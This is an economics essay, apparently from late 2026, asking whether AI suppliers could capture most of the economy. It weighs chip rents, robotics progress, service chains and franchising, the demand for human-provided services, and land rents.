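H100 rents have clearly risen recently, though the size of the rise depends on who measures it. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a rent of $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, and attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. By late November, rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026). But *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two figures for mid-October, $2.74 in actual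 transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, and the gap between them is wider than the whole monthly rise reported in September.

The comparison with three years ago is less certain. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a composite price of $6.62 for the second half of 2023 and a latest price of $2.82, so by that measure the H100 is much cheaper now. But the same price history also shows rents of $2.65 to $3.30 in late 2023, which are close to the latest price.

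Some old chips now rent for less than they did two years ago. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares median advertised rents in October 2024 and November 2026. Hourly rents rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest chips. Part of each change may come from a different mix of chips, since the listings change from month to month.

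If the amount of computing keeps growing quickly while its price holds steady, computing's share of the economy has to rise. This pattern could mean AI has created enough new uses to push σ for computing above 1. It could also come from a temporary shortage, which would end once factories caught up. Some analysts suspect tight credit, which would make sense if cloud companies were struggling to borrow for new chips and had to compete for the existing ones.

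Jones notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, and for now chips are one of them. Their scarcity adds to the advantage that chip makers and data centre owners already have over AI suppliers. Rents for the H100, which is now four years old, also count against Kshirsagar's estimate that AI chips are useful for only one to three years.

### When the last weak link goes

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects people to stop being the weak link around 2030, when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. After that, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks would no longer matter, and the remaining bottlenecks would be energy and similar limits. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's faster simulation.

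Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow. The disagreement is mostly about robots. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to include much of the recent progress in AI, but the 2030 forecast for robots extends a trend in cognitive tasks to physical ones.

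Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different problem with the simulations. They assume that new ideas improve machines at every task according to one fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. If AI does 90% of tasks at a hundredth of the human cost and σ is 0.5, each remaining human task takes ten times as much spending as an automated one, so companies could have far more to gain from automating it. Coey also suggests modelling digital workers as a separate kind of labour that companies can multiply by investing. He doubts that settings fitted to the past 40 years will still hold once AI helps with research, but concedes that nobody has yet built the improved model.

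Full automation wouldn't necessarily give AI suppliers all of the economy's income either. Trammell told Patel that nothing has yet been fully automated across its whole supply chain, and that even in US computer and electronics manufacturing only about half of the income goes to capital. Once machines produce some goods from start to finish, capital will receive all the income from those goods. But people's desire for more of them could fall faster than output grows, and the goods' share of spending would then shrink unless new automated goods kept appearing.

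Weak links limit AI's share of the economy but don't affect who owns the rest. If AI received 4% of spending, the other 96% could go to millions of small businesses or to a few very large ones. An AI supplier that expected its product to become nearly free would have good reason to spend its profits on whatever stayed scarce, such as power stations, building firms or clinics. This is how Carvalho's AI black hole would grow.

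## Physical production and local services

The last premise of the concentration argument is weaker the more of the economy consists of things an AI model can't produce. The obvious candidates are construction, transport, cooking, repair and farming. The table gives approximate US figures for 2024 from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Industry | Share of GDP | Share of jobs |
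|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 10% | 8% |
| Health care and social assistance | 8% | 14% |
| Construction | 4% | 5% |
| Transport and warehousing | 3% | 4% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 3% | 9% |
| Repair, personal and other services | 2% | 4% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 31% | 45% |

Shops and wholesalers account for about 12% of GDP, and utilities and mines for about 3%, which brings the total to nearly half. The physical share is larger in poorer countries, and about a quarter of the world's workers work in agriculture.

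Industry totals are a rough guide to how much work is physical, because car makers employ accountants and nurses spend hours on records. Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) classifies occupations instead. It finds that 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, can be done entirely from home. A single essential task that must be done on site rules out a whole job, so the other 63% includes plenty of screen work.

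Jobs that people could do from home earn about 46% of labor income. If labor income is about 60% of national income, those jobs earn about 28% of national income. An AI industry that took over all of them at today's wages would receive that 28%, but competition would probably push its share well below that. To receive much more than 28%, AI suppliers would have to do physical work, own the companies that do it, or charge those companies heavily.

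### A body, a place and a plant

Software alone can't lift a patient, weld a joint or strip a bed. Better robots would remove this barrier.

Other work has to happen where the customer is. A robot barber would still need a shop in the neighbourhood, and a blocked drain has to be cleared on site. This limits how many customers one outlet can serve, but a single company can own any number of outlets.

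Much production also needs facilities, permits and equipment that take years to obtain. An AI could quickly design a better power station, but the builders would still wait for planning permission, transformers and concrete. AI suppliers face this barrier themselves. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts AI's share of US electricity at 1.6% in 2024, and the highest projection it cites for 2028 is 7.2%. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2028 bill would be only about $23 billion. That is small relative to what AI suppliers hope to earn, but they can't run without electricity, and spending more doesn't get a grid built much faster.

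Long construction times slow the growth of physical output but do less to stop concentration, because a company with enough cash can buy existing plants.

### Robots at the end of 2026

Forecasts of general-purpose robots have a poor record. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected dozens of them in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst put the market for personal robots ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues nevertheless think general-purpose robots are now coming, and recent results support that view.

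In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Apptronik, a robot maker, tested it in its Apollo 2 humanoids on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line would need them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

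The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it covered or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, and a car needs ten, about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake (1 − 0.96¹⁰). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training was enough and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. If that holds for other jobs, the cost of moving a robot to a new task could become quite small.

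The same robot model's success rate varies widely between tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) relays laboratory results in which Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, up from zero for the previous model. It took a hanging mug down and set it on a table 75% of the time, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, up from zero.

General language models can now control robots too, without special training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports tests on ten simulated household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and Astra succeeded every time at fitting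 a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

Another set of simulated tests showed the same split. General models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space, but all four general models lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly until the testers told it to use the handles.

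Progress in robotics has sped up sharply. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and robots are still slow. In one test 新智元 describes, a system with a 90% success rate took more than half an hour per task on average.

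Playground projects that, if progress continues at its pace since September, the best system will be able to complete 90% of the hardest tasks in a major test of real robots in another year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. The projection extrapolates from only three months of progress. Even if it is right, the robot would save money over a worker who costs $30 an hour only on tasks that take the worker more than 24 minutes.

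Little of that $12 would pay for the robot's body. Unitree, a Chinese company, launched the G1, the humanoid in Artificial Analysis' simulation, at $16,000 in 2024. Spread over two years of full-time work, that comes to about $4 an hour, or 33 cents for a five-minute task. The G1 is light and can lift only two or three kilograms with each arm, and a sturdier robot would cost more. But if computing makes up most of the cost of robot labour, automating physical work would bring new revenue to AI suppliers and data centre owners, at least until competition reduced the price.

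Homes will probably be harder to automate than factories. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave Claude models everyday scenarios, first as text and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these aren't real-world rates, but an insurer would want much better results before covering a robot in a family kitchen.

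### How long a fleet takes to build

Even if robots worked perfectly tomorrow, making enough of them would still be a problem. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in factories worldwide in 2024, and about 4.7 million in use. Most are arms that repeat one movement behind a safety fence.

The United States has roughly 100 million jobs that people can't do from home. If manufacturers made 50,000 capable humanoid robots next year and doubled their output every year, they would need eleven years to make one for each of these jobs, even if every robot went to the United States. If each robot worked three shifts and replaced three people, the wait would shorten by less than two years. Most of the delay comes from the early years, when output is small, so a larger starting output or faster doubling would help more than a better robot.

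Driverless taxis are the best real example because the technology already works. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo doesn't publish how many cars it has in each city, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

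Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, using the state regulator's data, that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. The cars had no passenger, and so earned no fare, for nearly half their miles.

Herger asks in a title whether Waymo now gives four million rides a month across the country. At $20 a ride, that would bring in just under $1 billion a year, or 0.003% of US GDP. Uber handled about 11 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in 2024, more than 200 times as many as Waymo would in a year at that rate. Waymo is expanding faster now. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion that enlarged its service area by roughly a sixth in a single week. But seventeen years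 after the project began, Waymo is still a very small part of the transport industry.

### One plumbing job

Plumbing has all these difficulties. Suppose a plumber spends two hours and twenty minutes on a leak behind a customer's bathroom wall.

| Step | Minutes | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the call and quoting | 15 | Nearly all of it |
| Driving there | 30 | Drive the van in some cities, with the plumber still in it |
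| Finding the leak | 20 | Suggest causes from photos and pressure readings |
| Opening the wall, cutting and joining pipe | 45 | Advise |
| Testing and cleaning up | 15 | Check the readings |
| Paperwork and invoice | 15 | Nearly all of it |

AI could take over the call and the paperwork for a plumbing job, cutting the plumber's time from about 140 minutes to 110. The plumber could then do about 27% more jobs in the same time. If the software costs $3 on a $300 job, the AI supplier gets 1% of the bill. A driverless van would let the plumber rest or order parts on the way, but the plumber would still have to make the trip.

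The 45 minutes a plumber spends working behind the wall are much harder to automate than the work of the Mercedes robots, which picked known parts from known bins. A plumber works in a different house each time, often lying down, and has to pull hard on a seized fitting without cracking the pipe next to it. A mistake can flood the flat below. In many places, a licensed person also has to be responsible for the work.

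AI could change who does physical jobs before robots can do them. An apprentice wearing a camera could follow instructions from a model trained on thousands of similar leaks, while one experienced plumber supervised several apprentices from an office. Part of the knowledge that used to let a plumber start a business alone would then belong to the system's owner, as in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model. The work would still need people on site, but they might work for a national firm.

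### Local work with national owners

This has already happened in other services. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg (2023), in *The Industrial Revolution in Services*, used US census records of nearly every private workplace from 1977 to 2013. They left out farming, mining, education and commercial banking, sorted the rest into 445 industries, and counted how many places the firms in each industry served.

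At the Cheesecake Factory, a restaurant chain, cooks at a central kitchen in California develop each dish, then teach it to the managers of every restaurant. The dish is on menus across the country seven weeks later. Software calculates how many staff and how much food each restaurant needs each day. Hospitals have changed in a similar way. Those that belonged to a group employed 15% of US hospital workers in 1977 and 62% in 2013. Steward Health Care grew from six hospitals in 2010 to 38 by 2019, and its staff watched intensive-care patients in all of them from a single room near Boston.

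Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg explain the pattern as a choice of technology. A firm can pay a higher fixed cost for a system that lowers its costs in every town it serves. Suppose an outlet earns $120,000 a year in a large town and $80,000 in a small one, before paying $100,000 in local fixed costs. A chain with 200 outlets in large towns buys a $3 million system that raises each outlet's earnings by 30%. The chain gains $7.2 million a year, while a firm with one outlet would gain only $36,000, so the smaller firm doesn't buy the system. With the system, a small-town outlet would earn $104,000, which covers the local costs, so the chain moves into small towns too.

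The data fit this account. The largest 10% of firms in an industry gained share almost entirely by opening in new places, and their average workplace shrank relative to other firms'. Industries whose firms spread to more places also added more headquarters and research staff. Between 1977 and 2013, the leading firms' share of employment rose by about 15 percentage points in the smallest cities and hardly at all in the largest.

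The Cheesecake Factory is weaker evidence for the fixed-cost explanation than Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg suggest. Its headquarters staff grew from 140 to 450 between 2003 and 2018, but its restaurants also grew from 61 to 214. That is about two headquarters employees per restaurant in both years, which looks more like a cost that rises with each new outlet than a fixed cost. The hospital chain Steward also turned out to be a poor model, since it went bankrupt in 2024.

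National concentration rose in these industries while local concentration mostly fell. Suppose 100 towns of equal size each have one independent bakery. Then three national chains open in every town, and the four bakeries in each town split the sales equally. The three largest companies' share of national sales rises from 3% to 75%, while the largest bakery's share in each town falls from 100% to 25%.

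| | Largest bakery's share in each town | Concentration index in each town | National share of the three chains | National concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 10,000 | 0% | 100 |
| After | 25% | 2,500 | 75% | about 1,880 |

People in each town now have more choice, even though the national bakery industry is highly concentrated by the US antitrust agencies' threshold. In Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's data, the largest firm's share of employment in a typical local industry fell by about 20% in the largest cities and 35% in the smallest. However, their index of local sales concentration rose in the largest cities.

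Customers probably gained as chains expanded. Official price statistics track prices at existing outlets, so they miss the benefit when a better one opens. Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg estimate that the statistics therefore missed productivity growth of about 0.5% a year, or 19% over 35 years. The estimate depends on how readily they assume customers switch between firms. They had no data on profit margins, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain the chains kept.

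Even in official figures, US output per hour of work grew by 3% a year in food service and 2.9% in retail between 2000 and 2024, against 0.2% in manufacturing, the economist Dani Rodrik reports in *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (Oman Observer). Local services therefore need not become ever more expensive, despite what the Baumol effect would suggest. Chains have found ways to raise productivity in these services without robots.

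Two of Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's findings count against the wider fear about concentration. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they reported that the top firms' share of all US employment had stayed roughly stable because those firms had become more specialised. Walmart, for example, spread to more towns but didn't start running hospitals. General-purpose AI could weaken that specialisation, since one model can plan both menus and hospital rotas, though a firm would still need to know both businesses. Construction, the sector that includes plumbing contractors, also stayed mostly local through four decades of computers. Its average number of workplaces per firm rose by less than 2%, compared with about 24% in retail and 35% in finance.

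### Taking a cut from a distance

A company can also profit from local work without owning the outlet. In a franchise, a local owner pays to use a company's name and methods. Princeton SPIA's *New Industrial Revolution Sparked by Technology Gives Power to Service, Retail, Wholesale* quotes Rossi-Hansberg calling McDonald's a precedent for the chains in the study, although few services could copy it until information technology improved. Franchisees own about 95% of McDonald's restaurants. They hire the staff and buy the food, and in 2024 they paid the company about $10 billion in rent and nearly $6 billion in royalties, together roughly 13% of their sales. The census data record each outlet under its owner, so Hsieh and Rossi-Hansberg's figures understate the reach of such companies.

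Ride-hailing companies own even less. Uber's drivers supply the cars and most of the labour. Customers spent about $163 billion through Uber in 2024, and Uber recorded 27% of that, or $44 billion, as revenue. An AI supplier could take a similar position in plumbing if customers used its assistant to find plumbers and it charged the plumbers for the leads. On the $300 job, a 20% fee would bring in $60, twenty times as much as the software brought in.

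Such fees have limits. Construction, health care, transport, hospitality and repair make up about 20% of GDP. If distant companies took 15% of the value added in these industries, they would receive about 3% of GDP. Today, many franchisors and platforms would share that money. A plumber with regular customers can also ignore the assistant.

A company takes in far more by replacing workers than by taking a commission on their work. Suppose a ride costs $20 and the platform keeps $5. A human driver gets the other $15 and pays for the car out of it. In San Francisco, Waymo sells rides itself and takes the full $20. In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, which may keep its cut, but the rest goes to one company instead of thousands of drivers. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, also makes AI models and chips and runs data centres.

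If robots did all the work in those five industries, and robot suppliers collected the 60% of value added that now goes to labour, the suppliers would receive 12% of GDP on top of the fees. They could keep that much only if few companies sold capable robots.

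## Services people buy because a person provides them

Even if robots could do everything, people would keep some jobs as long as customers wanted a person to do them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, defined as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, art and handmade goods.

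Imas accepts that the labour share may fall as automation advances, but he argues that spending and jobs in rich countries will move towards the relational sector, which will remain a substantial part of the economy. Money that customers pay teachers and nurses doesn't go to AI suppliers, so a large relational sector would limit those suppliers' share of the economy.

### From cheap goods to human services

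Imas assumes that AI makes most goods and many services very cheap, which he calls "a big if". People would then have money left over. Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on things machines can make and $10,000 on tutors, carers and restaurants. If the price of the machine-made things halves, the household can buy everything it bought before and have $20,000 left. If it splits that money the way it splits its budget now, human services rise from 20% of its spending to 28%. If being richer leads it to spend half of the money on human services, they rise to 40%. The extra 12 points are an income effect, which adds to the Baumol effect that works through relative prices.

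Imas relies on a 2021 paper by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri for the size of income effects. They fitted a model to the long decline of farming, the rise and fall of manufacturing and the growth of services. Income effects explained over 75% of these shifts, and price changes about a quarter. The estimate supports the idea that richer people want more services, but it doesn't show that they want people to provide them, because services include phone contracts and online banking.

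Household budgets are more relevant evidence. In the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer also found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. But buyers don't see some of that labour, so a diner may care about the waiter but not about who washed the pans.

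Imas's business example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to improve its margins, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had led more customers to stay. Of these changes, only the notes involve a person, and the case doesn't show how many of those customers would leave for a machine-run café next door at half the price.

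### What people will pay for a human maker

Imas thinks people want relational goods partly because other people can't have them. He and Kristof Madarasz tested this by telling participants that a random group couldn't get a product. Willingness to pay roughly doubled, although the product was the same and the participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. Imas expects spending on such things to keep rising with income because the desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy.

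With Graelin Mandel, Imas then asked people to bid real money for art prints. The descriptions varied in how much AI had contributed and whether the print was the only copy or, as Imas told Patel, one of 500. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas said on the podcast that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, although the essay reports the 21% increase. He concludes that people see anything AI helped make as easy to reproduce.

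Exclusivity explains the appeal of human work better in art than in nursing, since few patients value a nurse more because other patients don't have one. Other studies have tested whether people prefer human work for its own sake. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful and valuable, after hearing that a machine had made them. Researchers found similar effects for music and for the credibility of news headlines.

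A lower opinion of AI work doesn't always reduce what people will pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Participants rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent just as long reading it and offered as much money and work to finish it. This may be because readers want to know how a story ends whoever wrote it, whereas people who buy a print keep it on display.

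The premium also requires buyers to know who made the product. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans?* (2026) describes a study in which people thought less of a sender who disclosed using AI to write a message, but suspected nothing when the sender didn't mention it. According to its full title, *Beauty Is Human* similarly found that people who love AI-generated pictures think a human made them. Sellers can therefore charge the human premium for machine-made work unless buyers can check. For this reason, some illustrators now film themselves at work, while audiences at live performances can already see who is performing.

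### Doctors and therapists

Health care employs far more people than art does, so patients' preferences matter more for the size of the relational sector. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, describes Simon Friis and James Riley's survey of 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that was better and cheaper than people. Even then, they rejected automation for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. But Friis and Riley say that few occupations stay off limits, and their survey measured what people approve of, which may differ from what they would buy.

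Patients' preference for human doctors may depend mostly on how good they think AI is. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 62.9% said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. But in Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?*, patients choosing between different kinds of care cared more about the AI's performance than about having a human involved. They also wanted formal oversight, such as approval by the US drug regulator. If accuracy and safeguards are most of what patients want from a doctor, their preference for a human could fade as AI improves.

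Therapy has some of the strongest evidence both for and against a preference for human providers. Participants rated AI-written therapy transcripts as more empathetic than real ones until they learned the source, according to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, though the researchers used only three transcripts of each kind. Psychiatric News' *For psychotherapy patients, no AI is better than any AI* covers a survey by Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell in which people rated therapists who used AI to improve their communication far below those who used no AI, even when the therapists disclosed using it.

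These preferences may not last. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then assigned some of them to the one they hadn't picked. After a five-minute text chat, the chatbot did better than the human only among people who had chosen it. But talking to it changed preferences for future conversations even among people who had wanted a human. People who grow up confiding in chatbots might value a human listener less than people surveyed today do.

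### How large the sector could be

Imas estimates that these sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly 30% of workers. That count includes hospital accountants and hotel laundry staff, whom customers never meet. Imas told Patel that a better test is whether customers would pay more to keep a person in some part of the job. AI could do a doctor's paperwork and phone calls, and the job would still be relational if patients paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person. He said economists haven't collected this data.

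As a rough calculation, if those 50 million people earn 30% of all wages, and wages are 60% of national income, they receive 18% of national income. If customers cared about the human in only a quarter of that work, that quarter would account for 4.5% of national income at today's prices, though the Baumol effect could raise that share.

Music is a useful test because machines have been able to replace musicians for a century. *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, from the Washington think tank EIG, points out that people still pay to hear bad bands in bars when they could listen to Johnny Cash at home almost for free. Using census data, EIG (2026) counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in the United States, the most since at least 1850. The demand is real, but it supports only about 0.1% of American workers.

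Some jobs could also stay with people even if customers had no preference for human workers. The economist Pascual Restrepo, as reported in Fortune (2026), divides work into bottlenecks, such as energy and science, and supplementary work that the economy could grow without, such as hospitality and live performance. He expects AI to take over all the bottlenecks but perhaps leave much of the supplementary work to people, because computing power would be worth more elsewhere. A café would then hire a barista only while the barista cost less than a machine, so these jobs could last without their wages making up much of national income.

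### Trammell's objection from new goods

Trammell, the Epoch economist, thinks human services will slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it. He begins Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) with the best case for the other side, in which people get tired of machine-made goods. One version of his model measures a person's satisfaction as

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

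K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person, and L is the quantity of human services. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods could ever provide. K can grow without limit, but L can't, because there is at most one worker per person. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, so the ratio of spending on machine-made goods to spending on human services is

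K × e^(−K/N) ÷ (L × e^(−L))

The table sets L at 1. In the middle column, N stays at 1 because nobody invents anything new. In the last column, new inventions make N grow as fast as K.

| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Human services' share of spending, no new goods | Human services' share of spending, new goods keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 92% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9% |

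If invention is slower, human services' share can fall and then recover. When N grows only as fast as the square root of K, for example, the share falls to about 40% but climbs back to 99% by the time K reaches 100. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will invent things that people want more than another hour of someone's time.

Trammell thinks history suggests that people will keep inventing new things to buy. His discussion with Patel used the example of an economist in Mongolia in 1400, who could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share they spend on singers is still close to zero. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as other companies kept inventing new sodas,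 even though only Coca-Cola could make the original and it could limit the supply.

Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong comparison because most relational work is in jobs like medicine and teaching. This is a good answer to the Mongolian example, since modern economies spend far more on doctors and teachers than medieval ones did. But until now patients have needed human doctors because no machine could replace them, so the growth of health care doesn't show how much patients would pay for a human once a machine was just as good.

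Imas also points to today's billionaires, who can buy any machine-made product and still spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal service. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replied that the rich have always spent more than the poor on human services, yet whole societies have become hundreds of times richer without shifting their spending toward those services. Knowing how a rich person lived in medieval England wouldn't help anyone predict the budget of an American with $40,000 today. Hubmer's work also supports Trammell. Richer households buy more labour-intensive goods, but the US labour share fell anyway because companies kept finding new uses for capital.

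Time also limits demand for these services, because an hour with a human guide is an hour away from something else, and the alternatives keep improving. Trammell expects that rich people who prefer Waymo's driverless cars wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Chess, which he raises himself, may be the best evidence against him. Computers play it far better than any person, but people still spend more to watch humans than computers.

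### Who pays the people

Patel objects that even a thriving human economy would lose money. A barista spends part of each day's wages on machine-made goods. Because the machines that make those goods don't buy coffee, less of the money goes to people each time it changes hands.

The leaked money does reach the machines' owners, though, and they might buy a coffee. If workers spend a fraction a of their income on human services and owners spend a fraction b of theirs, human services settle at this share of all income:

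b ÷ (1 − a + b)

If workers and owners both spend 40% of their income on human services, those services receive 40% of all income. If workers still spend 40% but owners spend only 5%, because they reinvest the rest or buy machine-made goods, the share falls to about 8%. If owners spend nothing on human services, it falls to zero.

The size of the relational sector therefore depends on who owns the machines. If millions of people held shares in them through their pensions, b might reflect how ordinary households spend. If a few founders owned most of them, b would depend on what those founders wanted. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but leaves most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres. Imas answers that investment would become less profitable once people had enough machine-made goods, so the rich would spend more, and that past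 tycoons eventually built libraries. Trammell and Patel reply that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth. Only a few such people are needed for this to happen, especially if they live much longer than past tycoons did.

Some critics worry that the owners will hire people, but on unpleasant terms. The Irish Times column warns that if the gains from automation go to a small group, everyone else could be left competing to please them. For 100,000 rich households to keep 50 million people in work, each would need a staff of 500. Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, asks how people would get relational jobs in the first place. Imas's argument depends on incomes rising widely enough to pay for the shift, and he worries more about developing countries whose economies depend on making commodities for rich ones.

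A large relational sector also wouldn't have to consist of small businesses. Imas concedes that a tailor or a teacher may still work for someone else's profit. Starbucks, his example of customers wanting a human touch, is a chain worth $112 billion.

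## Land, housing and other assets in fixed supply

More people can train as nurses if demand rises, but nobody can add building plots to the centre of Paris. The economist David Ricardo argued in the early nineteenth century that growth would therefore favour landowners. An aristocracy owned much of Britain's land at the time (Tax Research UK, 2026), and he thought its members could gain simply by owning something scarce.

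Ricardo's theory started with farmland. Suppose a year's work on the best fields produces 10 sacks of grain, and the same work on second-best fields produces 8. While some second-best land is still free, farmers will pay up to 2 sacks a year to use a best field. If the population grows and farmers have to plough fields that yield only 6 sacks, the rent on the best fields rises to 4 sacks and the second-best fields start to earn 2, although the owners have done nothing.

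A house site can earn rent in the same way. Suppose two families each have $50,000 a year and want the last available site in a popular city. Each spends $30,000 on goods and will pay whatever is left for the site, so its rent is $20,000. If automation cuts the cost of the same goods to $10,000, the rent rises to $40,000. The winning family consumes what it did before, and the landowner receives the whole saving without selling any AI. In practice, families would keep some of the money or move somewhere cheaper, so a landowner would usually get only part of it.

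Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have applied the idea to machines that can do any work. According to *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary of their work, growth then depends on whatever still can't be reproduced, and the gains go to its owners.

### When cheap goods raise rents

Cheap goods raise rents only if people end up spending less on them, as Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows with a small model. People own a general resource, which can stand for working time. They can use it directly, for example as personal services, or turn it into automated goods. They also rent land, whose quantity is fixed. In equilibrium, total land rent equals

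(β ÷ γ) × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of the resource, and qX is spending on automated goods (price times quantity). β ÷ γ is how much people spend on land for every dollar of the resource they use directly. In the table, M is $100 and β ÷ γ is 0.5.

| Spending on automated goods | Land rent | Land's share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $10 | 9% |
| $60 | $20 | 17% |
| $20 | $40 | 29% |

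If the price of automated goods fell a hundredfold, the economy could end up in any of these rows. Spending moves down the table and rents rise if people soon have enough of the goods, but it moves up and rents fall if they keep finding new uses for them.

This makes land a poor safeguard against concentration. If people wanted so much AI that its suppliers' share of spending grew, land's share would shrink. Rents would therefore limit the suppliers mainly when cheap AI was already limiting them. Song also assumes competition. A supplier that charged far more than its costs would keep part of the saving, and its shareholders could use that money to bid for the land.

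### House prices since 1870

*No Price Like Home*, by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, assembles house prices for 14 rich countries back to 1870. The first eighty years of data give little support to Ricardo. Incomes and populations grew a great deal before the Second World War, but house prices barely changed after inflation. Residential land was no more expensive in the 1960s than in 1913.

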